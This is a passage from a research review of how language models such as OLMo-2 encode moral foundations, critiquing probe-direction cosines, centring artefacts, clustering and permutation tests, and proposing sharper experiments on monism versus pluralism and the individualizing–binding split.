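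If we instead contrast each foundation with the average of the other five, the shared part cancels, leaving the foundation's specific part minus the average of the others' specific parts. The cosine between any two of these new directions is −0.2, however large the shared part was.

Contrasting each of k categories with all the others forces the average cosine to about −1/(k−1). This is −1 for two categories, which is why the toy directions for cruelty and cheating became exact opposites. It is −0.25 for five foundations and about −0.05 for 20 values. This happens even if the specific parts are not at right angles. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026), a paper on how neural networks arrange the categories they learn, proves that the average is exactly −1/(k−1) for any set of vectors that have equal lengths after centring. The paper also withdraws evidence that the same team had based on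 such an average in an earlier report.

The mistake is easy to make because a real pattern, the simplex, produces the same number. In a simplex, which *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes as an arrangement of maximal separation, k vectors span k − 1 dimensions and every pair has a cosine of exactly −1/(k−1), as with three vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. Centring the data for six categories would produce an average cosine of −0.2 anyway, so finding that average is not evidence that the model keeps the categories as far apart as possible. Only the variation of the individual cosines around the average can show how close the arrangement is to a simplex.

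Yu and colleagues compute directions that contrast one foundation with the remaining ones. Arithmetic alone would give these directions an average cosine near −0.25, so such a value would not mean that the model treats the foundations as opposed. Comparing it with Reblitz-Richardson's 0.26 would be meaningless, even if both came from the same model and the same sentences.

Subtracting the same pool of neutral text from every category raises the cosine between their directions, because whatever distinguishes that pool from the rest of the material enters every direction. Reblitz-Richardson demonstrates the effect with six non-moral concepts: sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The average cosine is 0.013 when each concept has its own matched contrast and 0.53 when all six share a pool of 40 neutral statements. By the formula for equal cosines, the participation ratio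 drops from 6.0 to 2.5, although the probes reach perfect accuracy in both cases.

Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) raise a similar worry about their own results in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* They computed directions for eight roles in reasoning, such as planner and verifier, by prompting models to adopt or avoid each role. Without centring, the participation ratio was between 1.85 and 3.74 in four models. That could mean the roles overlap inside the models, but Herrmann and colleagues used the same prompt template for every role, which they warn can lower the ratio by itself.

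The same thing may have happened when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the moral analysis on 30 short scenarios from a published set, five for each foundation, and contrasted them with a shared neutral baseline. The centred count was again 5 at every layer of OLMo-2 7B, which Reblitz-Richardson presents as part of a successful replication. But the average cosine was now between 0.42 and 0.62, depending on the layer, and a cosine of 0.62 implies a participation ratio of at most 2.1. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the high cosines to the small sample. But small samples mostly add unrelated errors, which lower cosines, so it seems more likely that the scenarios share something, such as their style, that the neutral texts lack.

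The participation ratio also depends on the method used to find the directions. At layer 0 of OLMo-2 1B, it is 4.8 with probe weights and about 3.3 with differences in means. Across closely related models, the ratio for the same six foundations ranges from about 2 to almost 5, depending on the texts and the method, while the centred count is 5 in every case.

None of these figures supports the stronger claim by Yu and colleagues that language models separate moral content into "multiple, irreducible geometric dimensions". Their evidence is that posts about any two foundations can be told apart, which is possible with only one dimension. If a model placed the foundations at different points on a single scale of harm, with care at the top and authority at the bottom, a direction could separate each of the ten pairs, but all ten directions would be parallel. Showing that there are several dimensions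 requires comparing the directions with each other.

### Label directions and moral content

Six directions, one for each moral category, span at most six dimensions, however rich a model's representation of morality is. The number they span reflects the researcher's six labels and how the model encodes them, and morally relevant content may occupy many more dimensions. Counting the dimensions spanned by individual sentences does not solve the problem, because sentences also differ in ways unrelated to morality. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) needed 385 dimensions to capture 90% of the variation in the differences between single moral texts and their neutral partners.

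One way to look for moral content beyond the six labels is to examine situations in which two foundations conflict. Reblitz-Richardson used the 300 short dilemmas for this, 20 for each of the 15 possible pairs of foundations. The one about the nurse and the painkiller, for example, sets care against authority. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a new probe for each of the 15 pairs, to separate its dilemmas from matched neutral text, and take its weights as the direction of that kind of dilemma. At their best layers these probes averaged 94% accuracy, on only about four test pairs each.
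2. Take the two foundation directions computed earlier from single sentences, such as those for care and authority. Together they define a plane.
3. Project the dilemma direction onto this plane and square the length of the projection. A result of 1 would mean that the dilemma direction is a pure mixture of the two foundations, and 0 would mean that it has nothing to do with them.

All moral directions have something in common, so a random direction's score of about 0.001 is too easy a standard. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also projected each dilemma direction onto the planes of foundations that the dilemma does not involve.

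In OLMo-2 1B, about 12% of a dilemma direction lies in the plane of its own two foundations, and about 4% in the planes of unrelated pairs. These figures use the best layer for each kind of dilemma, which exaggerates the gap. Averaged over all layers, they are 9.1% and 3.9%. The gap is present at every layer. The best-layer figures are similar in OLMoE-1B-7B (12% and 4.5%) and OLMo-2 7B (9% and 3%). Dilemmas that share a foundation also have more similar directions than dilemmas that do not, with average cosines of 0.27 and 0.20 at layer 13.

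This result shows that some of the differences between the six foundation directions must be real, not just noise. If the directions were noisy copies of one moral direction, a dilemma about care and authority would overlap with those two no more than with fairness and sanctity. It does overlap more, and the dilemmas are different texts from the ones used to find the directions. But the differences may be partly about topic. The same language model wrote both sets of texts, and it probably put patients and injuries into both the care dilemmas and the care sentences.

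The remaining 88% is harder to interpret. Projecting onto the span of all six foundations raises the average share only from 9.1% to 10.9%, so the other four foundations account for little of it. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that much of the remainder represents the conflict itself, a moral tension that the model encodes before resolving it, but also says that differences in style between the dilemmas and the single sentences probably contribute.

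There is good reason to doubt the conflict explanation. Reblitz-Richardson also compared directions for the same foundation from two sources, the sentence pairs and the 30 published scenarios. In OLMo-2 7B, their cosines were between 0.07 and 0.21, which square to shares of 0.5% to 4%. A direction for care from one source therefore lies almost entirely outside the direction for care from the other, with no dilemma involved. The comparison is rough, because it uses differences in means and only five scenarios per foundation, but it shows that a large remainder is normal when the texts change. A better test of whether models represent moral conflict would compare the dilemmas with stories in the same style in which the two foundations agree.

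### Decodability and dimensionality together

Dimensionality can be high when decodability is at chance, as in the untrained model, or low when decodability is above chance, as in the earlier example of a model that represents only wrongdoing in general. The table shows what each combination would mean for a set of moral categories, with dimensionality measured by the participation ratio without centring.

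| Decodability | Dimensionality | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model registers each category and encodes the categories differently. Moral Foundations Theory and morality-as-cooperation both predict this, but unrelated topics would also produce it. The trained OLMo-2 1B belongs here. |
| High | Low | The probes rely on a few components that the categories share. A single component could be harm, wrongness in general or a difference in style between moral and neutral text. A circle of values would give two dimensions. |
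| Low | High | The directions are mostly noise. The untrained OLMo-2 1B belongs here. |
| Low | Low | The directions have something in common that does not identify the categories, such as the wording of a shared prompt. |

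## Whether one moral axis underlies the categories

The six foundation directions in OLMo-2 1B have something in common but also differ, which is compatible with both sides of an old dispute between moral monists and pluralists. According to the course notes *Moral Pluralism*, mondist theories hold that all genuinely moral concern has one basis, most likely harm, while pluralist theories hold that there are several kinds of moral concern with no common measure. Moral Foundations Theory is pluralist, while dyadic morality accepts many different values but is monist about what makes a violation immoral.

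Applied to a language model, monism and pluralism make different predictions about the component that the moral directions share. Monism predicts that this component tracks perceived harm, and that the directions for betrayal and cruelty differ only in detail about who was harmed and how. Pluralism allows that the shared component may only mark a text as being about morality, and predicts that the unshared parts themselves affect how wrong the model rates an act.

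### Collapse, isolation and integration

Reblitz-Richardson distinguishes three patterns: collapse, which requires an average cosine above 0.95; isolation, which requires an average near 0; and integration, which lies between them. An average of 0.26 falls in the range for integration, but so would 0.1 or 0.7. If all the cosines were equal, the shared component would account for 10% of each direction's squared length at an average of 0.1 and 70% at 0.7. Integration also requires the cosines to reflect known relations. Reblitz-Richardson tested one, the division into individualizing and binding foundations, and found no evidence that the cosines reflect it.

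The patterns do not match the theories one to one. Collapse to a single direction would fit strict monism if that direction represented harm. Isolation would fit neither theory well, because monists expect a common core and pluralists accept that the foundations are correlated in people. Integration is compatible with both monism and pluralism.

### What the three cosines rule out

Reblitz-Richardson used the non-moral directions discussed earlier, with matched and with pooled contrast text, as controls for the moral ones. All three sets come from layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B:

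| Six directions for | Contrast text | Average cosine | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations | A matched twin for each sentence | 0.26 | 39% |
| Sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic | A matched twin for each sentence | 0.013 | 18% |
| Non-moral concepts | One pool of 40 neutral statements | 0.53 | 61% |

The average cosine of 0.26 between the moral directions could be a by-product of the method if any six probes trained on this model's activations would have similar weights. The matched non-moral concepts test this possibility. Their directions are almost perpendicular to one another, even though they come from the same model, the same kind of probe and the same number of sentence pairs. Their probes also reach perfect accuracy, so the low cosine isn't due to probes that failed to find the concepts. An earlier version of the paper compared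 the moral directions only with random vectors, which can't test for this by-product because they don't come from the model. When Reblitz-Richardson resampled the sentence pairs, the gap between the moral and non-moral averages stayed between 0.20 and 0.24.

Using a shared pool of contrast text can create a large common axis even without any moral content. The moral directions avoid this problem because each moral sentence is paired with its own neutral version.

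Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the shared component is specific to morality relative to the matched non-moral concepts. Those concepts include tense and formality, which have little to do with each other, whereas the six foundations all belong to one domain. Six kinds of illness or six sports would probably share a component too, so a fairer comparison would use six categories from a single non-moral domain.

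The first component's share, in the last column, gives the same information as the average cosine, so it isn't a second piece of evidence. In all three sets, the formula for equal cosines predicts the share from the average cosine to within half a percentage point.

### Moral content or unpleasantness

Sentences about cruelty, betrayal and desecration are usually upsetting as well as moral, so the shared component might be only emotional charge. Reblitz-Richardson describes the control that would test this but did not run it. The control would pair emotionally charged sentences that have no moral content with neutral twins. For example, "The storm flattened her house" could be paired with "The storm missed her house." If directions for grief, illness and bad luck were as close to the moral directions as those are to each other, the shared component would probably be emotional and would not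 support the harm theory. If they were nearly perpendicular to the moral directions, emotional charge would not explain the shared component.

Sentiment is the only emotional concept among the six in the non-moral set, and one is not enough. A component common to emotional texts can raise the cosine between two directions only if both are emotional, so it cannot raise the cosine between any two directions in this set.

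Valence (how pleasant or unpleasant something is) is a prominent pattern in several language models. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues computed directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stories about characters who felt them. The first principal component of these directions correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of the emotions' valence. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found correlations of 0.83 and 0.76 in two open models. But *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) examined 14 models and could not detect a valence axis in three older, smaller ones. OLMo-2 1B may therefore not have a strong one.

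Yu and colleagues checked the emotional tone of their own scenarios with VADER, a program that scores sentiment from a word list and some simple rules. On its scale from −1 to 1, loyalty scenarios average +0.21, authority scenarios −0.19 and breaches of convention +0.01. Yu and colleagues conclude that a shared negative tone is unlikely to explain their directions. The scores are weak evidence for this, because VADER scores words rather than the events they describe. The care scenarios average only −0.07, although they describe people hurting or humiliating others. In one, a man cruelly cancels a blind date as soon as he sees the woman, but the description contains hardly any negative words.

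Even if the shared component is more than emotion, it need not be harm, because harmless acts can also break norms and cause bad feeling. The example in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* is an adult who spits in his own soup at a restaurant before eating it. He disgusts people, but they don't regard him as immoral in the way they would a thief. To isolate harm, a researcher would have to cancel both the broken norm and the bad feeling, and each choice of contrast text cancels something different:

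| Contrast text | What it mainly cancels | What the shared component could still be |
|---|---|---|
| Matched neutral sentences | Length, grammar and topic | A broken norm, bad feeling or harm |
| Breaches of convention | A broken norm | Bad feeling or harm |
| Upsetting events that are nobody's fault | Bad feeling | A broken norm or intentional harm |
| Disgusting breaches of convention, such as spitting in one's soup | A broken norm and much of the bad feeling | Mostly harm |
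| The other moral foundations | Everything the foundations have in common | Nothing |

Reblitz-Richardson uses the first kind of contrast, and Yu and colleagues use the second and the last.

### Earlier searches for a single moral direction

Older work on sentence embeddings, which represent a sentence as a list of numbers, has the same ambiguity. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, reported a "moral direction" in BERT, an early language model. They chose verbs that earlier work had ranked as positive, neutral or negative, such as "love", "help", "lie" and "steal", and turned them into questions like "Should I lie?" They took the first principal component of the questions' embeddings as the moral direction and scored new phrases by projecting their embeddings onto it.

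The scores correlated well with people's yes-or-no answers, at 0.78 for a group of 29 students and 0.79 for 234 online participants. Scores along the direction also depended on context. "Killing people" scored −1.0, while "killing time" scored 0.4.

It is doubtful that this reveals a single axis of morality, partly because the result depended on the choice of verbs. The first component explained 25.6% of the variation among the chosen verbs, but an average of only 14.7% among random sets of verbs, where its correlation with human opinion was moderate at best. If a list includes the best and worst actions, good versus bad is likely to be the main difference among them. The result also depended on the model. Schramowski and colleagues found no clear single direction in another model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, where the first two components explained 12.1% and 7.9% of the variation.

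Some of the scores also seem to reflect unpleasant associations. "Eating meat" scored −0.6 in BERT and 0.8 among the online participants, and "having a gun to defend myself" scored −0.7 and 0.0. A direction that separates good from bad may be real and useful but not specifically moral.

Later studies don't settle whether one moral axis underlies the categories. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (2024) found that in some models the first principal component predicted which situation was better for a person about as well as a version of BERT trained on such judgments. This wellbeing axis and the "moral direction" may be much the same contrast between good and bad. *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?* (2023) projected GPT-3.5's embeddings onto a fairness dimension built from earlier social science research, so it assumed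 a moral dimension instead of searching for one.

*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) derives a judgment axis from one task and a valence axis from 80 emotionally loaded words, then measures how closely the same texts' scores on the two axes agree. Applying this method to the component shared by the moral foundations would be an easy first step.

### From separable directions to pluralism

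Yu and colleagues argue that the inside of a language model favors pluralism over harm-based theories. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models learn from human discourse, so their activations reflect how people organize morality.
2. If morality came down to harm, a model would represent the foundations along a single axis.
3. Models represent the foundations as separable directions.
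4. Therefore the evidence supports pluralism.

The first premise is open to question because language statistics may not be evidence about human psychology at all, but the argument has problems even if we grant that premise.

The second premise is the weakest. A monist can accept that a model distinguishes kinds of wrong. A probe could probably learn different directions for texts about red cars and texts about blue cars, but that wouldn't show that color is basic to what a car is. Schein and Gray expect wrongs to vary widely. In their theory the agent can be a person, a corporation or a god, the victim can be a child, a nation or an immortal soul, and the damage can be physical, mental or spiritual. A model that represents who did what to whom would have different directions for cruelty, treason and blasphemy even if perceived harm were the only thing that made them wrong.

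The foundations may also differ in severity. Some studies found that intention mattered less when people judged incest than when they judged murder, and some researchers took this as a sign of distinct kinds of moral thinking. Schein and Gray object that people rate murder as worse, and that researchers should control for the amount of wrongness before drawing conclusions about its kinds. Directions in a model's representations that separate one foundation from another need the same control.

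The evidence for the third premise is also insufficient. Contrasting one foundation with another cancels whatever they share, so a model whose foundations share a large harm component could give exactly the same result as a model whose foundations share none. Contrasting each of the five foundations with breaches of convention keeps the shared component, and the cosines between the resulting directions would measure its size. Separation from non-moral posts does not measure it, because a single harm direction could separate all five foundations from those posts.

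If separability is evidence for pluralism, inseparability should be evidence against it, and loyalty and authority are close to inseparable in all 14 models. Yu and colleagues attribute the closeness of fairness, loyalty and authority to training that rewards compliance, and decline to treat it as evidence about Moral Foundations Theory. This caution is reasonable, but it applies equally to the foundations that do separate. Yu and colleagues are more careful in the appendix than in the conclusion. There they warn against reading the relations among foundations as a direct test of the theory as an account of human moral cognition, and they call the connection to dyadic morality unclear.

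Yu and colleagues also ask whether a model naturally "discretizes" morality, and Reblitz-Richardson tests this more directly. He used two clustering algorithms to group OLMo-2 7B's activations for moral sentences, without giving the algorithms the foundation labels. The groups were poorly defined, and their agreement with the foundations was at best 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the algorithms picked up the shared moral component instead. That seems unlikely, because a component present in every moral sentence could separate them only if its strength varied. The algorithms may have grouped the sentences by topic or wording. Either way, the foundations are not the main divisions in this model's activations.

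None of this establishes monism, because pluralism and the harm theory both predict a positive shared component. Pluralists can add that a cosine of 0.26 leaves about 74% of each direction's squared length unshared, which seems like a lot if harm alone underlies all the categories.

Monists can reply that the figure depends on the method, since the unshared part at layer 0 is 78% with probe weights but 59% with differences in means. More importantly, they can reply that measuring the size of the unshared part does not show what it does. It may consist of topic, vocabulary and estimation error, which do not make anything wrong.

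### A test that could separate the views

A test of monism has to specify which version it is testing. In a blog post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto accuse Gray and his colleagues of switching between two claims. The strong claim, the only one that conflicts with pluralism, is that all morality reduces to perceived harm. The weak claim is that harm is the most important or most accessible concern. Haidt, Graham and Ditto largely accept the weak claim, at least for Western cultures. They also say that the foundations were never meant to be isolated mechanisms, so finding harm in judgments of purity does not refute their theory.

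An obvious test would be to remove the harm direction from a model's activations and see whether a probe can still recognize texts about loyalty or purity. The toy model with three numbers per text shows why this would not work. After subtracting the neutral average, cruelty was (3, 4, 0) and cheating was (0, 4, 3). Suppose the middle number is perceived harm and nothing else affects how wrong an act seems, as the strong claim says. Deleting it leaves (3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3), and a probe can still recognize both. The test has to ask whether wrongness remains decodable, rather than whether the category does. It could go as follows:

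1. Collect texts about disloyalty and impurity that people rate as wrong but harmless. Match each with a text that they find equally strange and unpleasant but not wrong. Someone who burns his country's flag in private might go with someone who burns his own wedding photos.
2. Find the harm direction from unrelated texts, by contrasting deliberate injuries with accidental injuries of the same severity and with disgusting acts that hurt nobody.
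3. Train a probe to separate the wrong acts from the merely strange ones, and test it on new texts with different key words.
4. Subtract from every activation its component along the harm direction, retrain the probe and test it again. For comparison, do the same with random directions.

The strong claim is that people condemn the flag-burner because they perceive some harm, so the probe's accuracy should fall to chance once harm is removed. Pluralists would expect it to stay above chance.

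Choosing the texts is difficult because participants often see harm where researchers intended none. Schein and Gray cite a study in which 59% of participants named a victim of consensual incest. They also report that people see more harm in such acts when they must answer quickly, so some of the ratings should be made under time pressure. Suitable texts may still exist, because the correlation between perceived harm and condemnation across a set of purity violations was 0.70, which leaves about half of the variation in condemnation unexplained.

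Removing harm from the activations may be harder still. When *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* removed the valence axis from the model Qwen3-4B and retrained a probe for sentiment, the probe's AUC fell only from 0.909 to 0.907. Sentiment was apparently present along other directions too, and the same is probably true of harm. A researcher would therefore have to keep removing directions until a new probe could no longer detect harm in texts written to test for it. If wrongness were still decodable, that would count heavily against the strong claim as a description of the model. If wrongness disappeared along with harm, pluralists could object that the procedure had also destroyed other information. To answer them, the researcher would need to show that unrelated facts about the texts, such as whether they concern a family or a country, were as easy to decode as before.

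## Whether the foundations fall into individualizing and binding groups

Moral Foundations Theory groups care and fairness as individualizing foundations, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as binding foundations. If a language model's representations are grouped the same way, its directions for loyalty and authority should be closer to each other than either is to its direction for care.

A model is less likely to meet this prediction by accident than the predictions about single categories. A researcher who trains one probe on sentences labelled "care" and another on sentences labelled "loyalty" will get two directions from any model, because the labels already divide the sentences into two categories. Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017) acknowledge a similar limit in their brain-imaging study of harm and purity violations, comparing their use of stimuli sorted in advance to supervised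 learning. But each probe is trained only on sentences about its own foundation and neutral text, so the angles between the directions could come out in any order.

The prediction could still come true because of shared topics rather than shared moral content. Sentences about loyalty, authority and sanctity may all mention teams, bosses and churches, and a model would then represent them similarly.

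### The null result in OLMo

Reblitz-Richardson used the six-foundation list that includes liberty, which he counted as individualizing. At each layer, he took the average cosine between directions in the same group and subtracted the average for directions in different groups. This difference ranges from −0.014 to 0.007 over the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B, so directions in the same group are no closer than directions in different groups.

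He then compared the predicted grouping with the nine other ways of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. The p-value is the share of all ten splits that score at least as high as the predicted one, so it would be 0.10 if the predicted split scored highest. It lies between 0.40 and 0.80, with a median of 0.55, which is about what a split chosen at random would get. In OLMo-2 7B it ranges from 0.30 to 0.90 over 32 layers.

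The smallest p-value this test can produce is 0.10, so it could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold on any data. Reblitz-Richardson therefore reports no evidence for the groups rather than evidence against them. The size of the difference is still informative, and it is close to zero.

He also applied Ward's method, a clustering algorithm that starts with each of the six foundations in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the spread within clusters. It did not produce the predicted groups at any layer of the 1B or 7B model. The most consistent pattern in the 1B model is that care and sanctity share a cluster, which happens at 10 of 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both concern protecting something vulnerable, whether people or sacred things.

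The cosines give this explanation little support. Reblitz-Richardson publishes them for layers 0, 7 and 15. At all three, care and sanctity are less similar than the average pair (0.23 against 0.26 at layer 7), and neither is the other's closest neighbor. The three highest cosines at each layer are those among liberty, loyalty and authority. A clustering algorithm has to assign every foundation to a cluster, so care and sanctity may often be grouped together simply because neither fits with those three.

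### The effect of liberty

Liberty, one of that trio, falls on the wrong side of the predicted split. At layer 7, Ward's method merges loyalty with authority, adds liberty, merges care with fairness, and then adds sanctity to the larger cluster. This leaves one cluster of care and fairness and another of loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Apart from liberty, these match the theory's groups.

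Liberty was not on the theory's original list, so it is reasonable to test the grouping without it, and the published cosines are enough to do so. Each cell below gives the average same-group cosine minus the average cross-group cosine, then the grouping's rank among all splits of the same sizes.

| Treatment of liberty | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualizing, as in the study | 0.001 (4th of 10) | 0.005 (4th of 10) | 0.007 (4th of 10) |
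| Left out | 0.034 (1st of 10) | 0.042 (2nd of 10) | 0.069 (2nd of 10) |
| Binding | 0.052 (1st of 15) | 0.051 (1st of 15) | 0.087 (2nd of 15) |

So the null result depends heavily on one foundation, probably because sentences about oppression, like sentences about authority, describe people with power over others. The two probes may detect this shared subject matter even though the moral complaints are opposite.

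This is weak support for the theory, however, because the regrouping comes after the fact, the three layers share the same sentences, and the directions at layer 0 are unstable. Wherever the predicted split ranks second, the top split is care and sanctity against the other foundations, which Moral Foundations Theory does not predict. Where the predicted split ranks first, this alternative is at most about 0.005 behind.

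The score also comes mostly from the binding group. At layer 7, the cosines among loyalty, authority and sanctity average 0.29, compared with 0.24 for the cross-group cosines (without liberty), so the binding foundations look like a loose group in this model. Care and fairness do not look like a pair, because their cosine of 0.26 is equal to the average for all pairs.

### Distances between foundations in 14 models

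Yu and colleagues also predict, in the first version of their study, that care should be closer to fairness than to authority. They test this in the later version using pairwise distances between Reddit posts about different foundations, where a small distance means the model hardly separates the pair.

The distances between the foundations do not reproduce the two groups. In 12 of the 14 models, fairness is closer to authority than to care, and the exceptions are the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B. In 12 models, sanctity stands apart from all the other foundations, even loyalty and authority, which are supposed to be in its group. The representations of loyalty and authority barely differ, which does fit the prediction. Yu and colleagues summarize the pattern as care on its own, sanctity on its own, and fairness, loyalty and authority in the middle.

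The results from OLMo-2 1B partly match this. Loyalty and authority have the highest cosine at layers 7 and 15, and fairness is closer to authority than to care at all three published layers, so two quite different methods give the same unpredicted position for fairness. Their results differ for sanctity, whose nearest neighbor in OLMo is authority. The distance between two sets of posts reflects every difference between them, including topic, and Reddit posts about sanctity may just have unusual subjects. Matched neutral sentences remove more of these unrelated differences.

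Yu and colleagues suggest that training that rewards compliance explains fairness's position. Instruction tuning can't be the main source of that effect, since six of their seven base models and the base model OLMo-2 1B show the same pattern. The content of the fairness texts seems a simpler explanation, since many of them are presumably about cheating, which means breaking rules, and authorities enforce rules.

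Human data do not always show the two groups either. Yu and colleagues cite network analyses of questionnaires in which the foundations often form a single connected network, and the relations between them vary across societies.

### Two studies that report the groups

Abootorabi and colleagues find the split between individualizing and binding foundations that Reblitz-Richardson did not, but they use a different list of foundations and group them differently. They divide fairness into equality and proportionality, and count care and equality as individualizing and proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity as binding. Cheating probably falls under proportionality, because a cheat gets more than he has earned. If so, their list moves the rule-breaking part of fairness to the binding group, where the geometry in the other two studies suggests it belongs.

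They started from Reddit posts on which at least three trained annotators agreed about a single foundation, and turned them into questions with contrasting answers, 200 for each foundation. They then compared several ways of extracting a direction from these examples in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B:

- With four methods based on differences between activations, same-group cosines exceed cross-group cosines by 0.04 to 0.10.
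- With three methods that search for whatever direction changes the model's answers, the difference lies between −0.03 and 0.03.
- With raw activations, it is about 0.001.

The last figure is less of a contrast than it seems, because raw activations for different texts usually have much in common. Their cosines are probably all near 1, which leaves little room for a difference. The four successful methods all start from the same texts and the same kind of contrast, so they are not four independent confirmations.

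It is also unclear how much evidence a difference of 0.10 provides. Abootorabi and colleagues report no p-value, and the difference averages exactly zero over the 15 ways of dividing six foundations into groups of two and four. Unless all the splits tie, some must come out positive whatever the model encodes, so the predicted split has to be compared with the other 14. The groups also differ in size. Six of the seven same-group pairs are pairs of binding foundations, and only one is care with equality. If the six binding cosines were all 0.10 higher than every other cosine, the difference would be 0.086, even though care and equality would be no closer to each other than to loyalty. A result of this size is therefore compatible with the pattern in OLMo, where only the binding side looks like a group.

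The other positive result comes from *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* (Karami, Zandi and Hatami, 2025), which compares several mid-sized models with human judgments and brain activity. It reports a hierarchical geometry consistent with Moral Foundations Theory, and separate dimensions for individual foundations and for the higher-order groups.

The hierarchy comes from representational similarity analysis, which measures how similar the activations are for every pair of texts and correlates these similarities with the ones a theory predicts. Here the natural prediction is that texts about the same foundation are most similar, texts about different foundations in the same group are less similar, and texts from different groups are least similar.

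A good fit to all three levels can come entirely from the similarity between texts about the same foundation. Suppose there are six foundations with ten texts each, and a model gives every same-foundation pair a similarity of 1 and every other pair 0, so the groups have no effect. If the theory predicts 2, 1 and 0 for the three levels, the correlation is still 0.79. To test the groups, one has to leave out the same-foundation pairs and check whether, for example, texts about loyalty resemble texts about authority more than they resemble texts about care.

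The separate dimensions need a similar check. Karami and colleagues found them with partial least squares correlation, which finds the directions in activation space that vary most closely with information the researcher supplies. The method always produces perpendicular directions, so the fact that these are perpendicular tells us nothing about the model. With thousands of numbers per activation, the method could probably also find a dimension for an arbitrary grouping of the foundations. The evidence would be convincing if the individualizing–binding dimension made better predictions on new texts than dimensions built for the other possible groupings.

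### How much depends on the texts

Reblitz-Richardson's replication on 30 scenarios from the Moral Foundations Vignettes gives some idea of how far these small differences can be trusted, although he reports no test of the two groups on these items. Clifford and colleagues published the vignettes in 2015, along with the share of survey respondents who assigned each one to its intended foundation. Reblitz-Richardson used the five with the highest share for each foundation.

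For each foundation, the direction from the vignettes has a positive but low cosine with the direction from the sentence pairs, at most 0.21. The same method gives an average cosine of 0.41 between directions for different foundations within the original sentence pairs. Changing the source of the texts therefore changes a direction more than changing the foundation does. Group differences of a few hundredths could easily come from the choice of sentences.

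Reblitz-Richardson regards the positive cosines as a sign that the directions reflect the model rather than one dataset, but a component common to all moral text would also make them positive. Comparing every vignette direction with every sentence-pair direction, which gives 36 cosines, would be more informative. If the theory is right, care in one source should be closest to care in the other, then to fairness and liberty, and furthest from loyalty, authority and sanctity. These comparisons would also exclude similarities that arise only because the same author wrote two sets of sentences.

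Another approach is to group the sentences without using their labels. Reblitz-Richardson did this with moral sentences in OLMo-2 7B. His clusters barely matched the six foundations, but they are also relevant to the two larger groups. He tried two to eight clusters and kept the number that separated the sentences most clearly.

He did not compare the clusters with the individualizing and binding groups, but their agreement with the foundations (an adjusted mutual information of 0.03 at best) is low enough to rule out a close match with the two groups as well. Two clusters that matched the groups exactly would have scored about 0.55 against the six foundation labels, on the most common version of the index. So the two groups are not the main way these sentences differ either. Clustering mostly picks up the largest differences, though, so the sentences could still divide weakly into the two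 groups.

### What a conclusive test would need

The lower limit on the p-value applies to every study that tests the groups by relabelling whole foundations. It depends only on the number of foundations and the sizes of the groups.

| Foundations | Group sizes | Possible splits | Lowest possible p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (the original list) | 2 and 3 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 (with liberty) | 3 and 3 | 10 | 0.10 |
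| 6 (with fairness divided) | 2 and 4 | 15 | 0.067 |
| 7 (with liberty and with fairness divided) | 3 and 4 | 35 | 0.029 |

This kind of test cannot reach p = 0.05 with only five or six foundations. Adding layers, models or sentences would not help, because each relabelling moves a foundation to the other group in all of them at once. Even if the predicted split ranked first in all 14 of Yu and colleagues' models, the p-value would be 0.10. With seven foundations the result could be significant, but only if the predicted split ranked above all 34 alternatives.

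The test should shuffle whole foundations between the two groups, even though shuffling the 240 individual sentences would get around the limit by allowing an enormous number of arrangements. Sentences about the same foundation resemble each other, so any grouping that keeps the foundations whole is likely to beat a random mixture of sentences. If the test shuffled sentences, all ten splits could come out significant, including the nine that conflict with the theory.

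Resampling the sentences within each foundation is more useful because it gives a margin of error for the difference between same-group and cross-group cosines, and for the gap between the predicted split and its closest alternative. With only 40 sentence pairs per foundation, the gap of 0.005 or less between the predicted split and the care–sanctity split would probably be well within that margin.

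A true item-level test needs a prediction about sentences that differ within a foundation. The theory provides one, because it distinguishes the groups by what they protect. Some betrayals hurt one person, such as a friend whose secret someone reveals, while others hurt a group, such as a team that a player deserts. If the individualizing–binding distinction organizes the model's activations, the first kind should lie closer to care and the second closer to authority. The test could work like this:

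1. Write 40 sentences for each foundation, half with an individual victim and half with a group as the victim. Match the halves on topic, and have people rate how wrong each act is so that severity can be equalized.
2. Find directions for care and authority from other sentences by other authors, and score the new sentences on both.
3. Within each foundation, shuffle the "individual" and "group" labels and recalculate the difference in scores. A single foundation allows more than 100 billion arrangements, so the lower limit on the p-value no longer matters.

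A supporter of the theory could object that the grouping concerns whole foundations and implies nothing about the victims of particular acts. If so, the item-level result would test only the explanation for the groups.

Any of these tests should also include a positive control, which Reblitz-Richardson notes he did not run. One could apply the same procedure to six categories with an obvious grouping, such as three sports and three illnesses. If that split did not rank first, a null result for the moral foundations would mean very little.

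## Whether values form Schwartz's circle

Schwartz's theory makes much more specific predictions than Moral Foundations Theory, which predicts only which of a few foundations belong together. The positions of two values on Schwartz's circle determine how similar they should be, so twenty values give 190 pairs, each with a prediction to check. Finding several dimensions would support Moral Foundations Theory, whereas the best result for Schwartz's theory would be exactly two.

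### Twenty values in two dimensions

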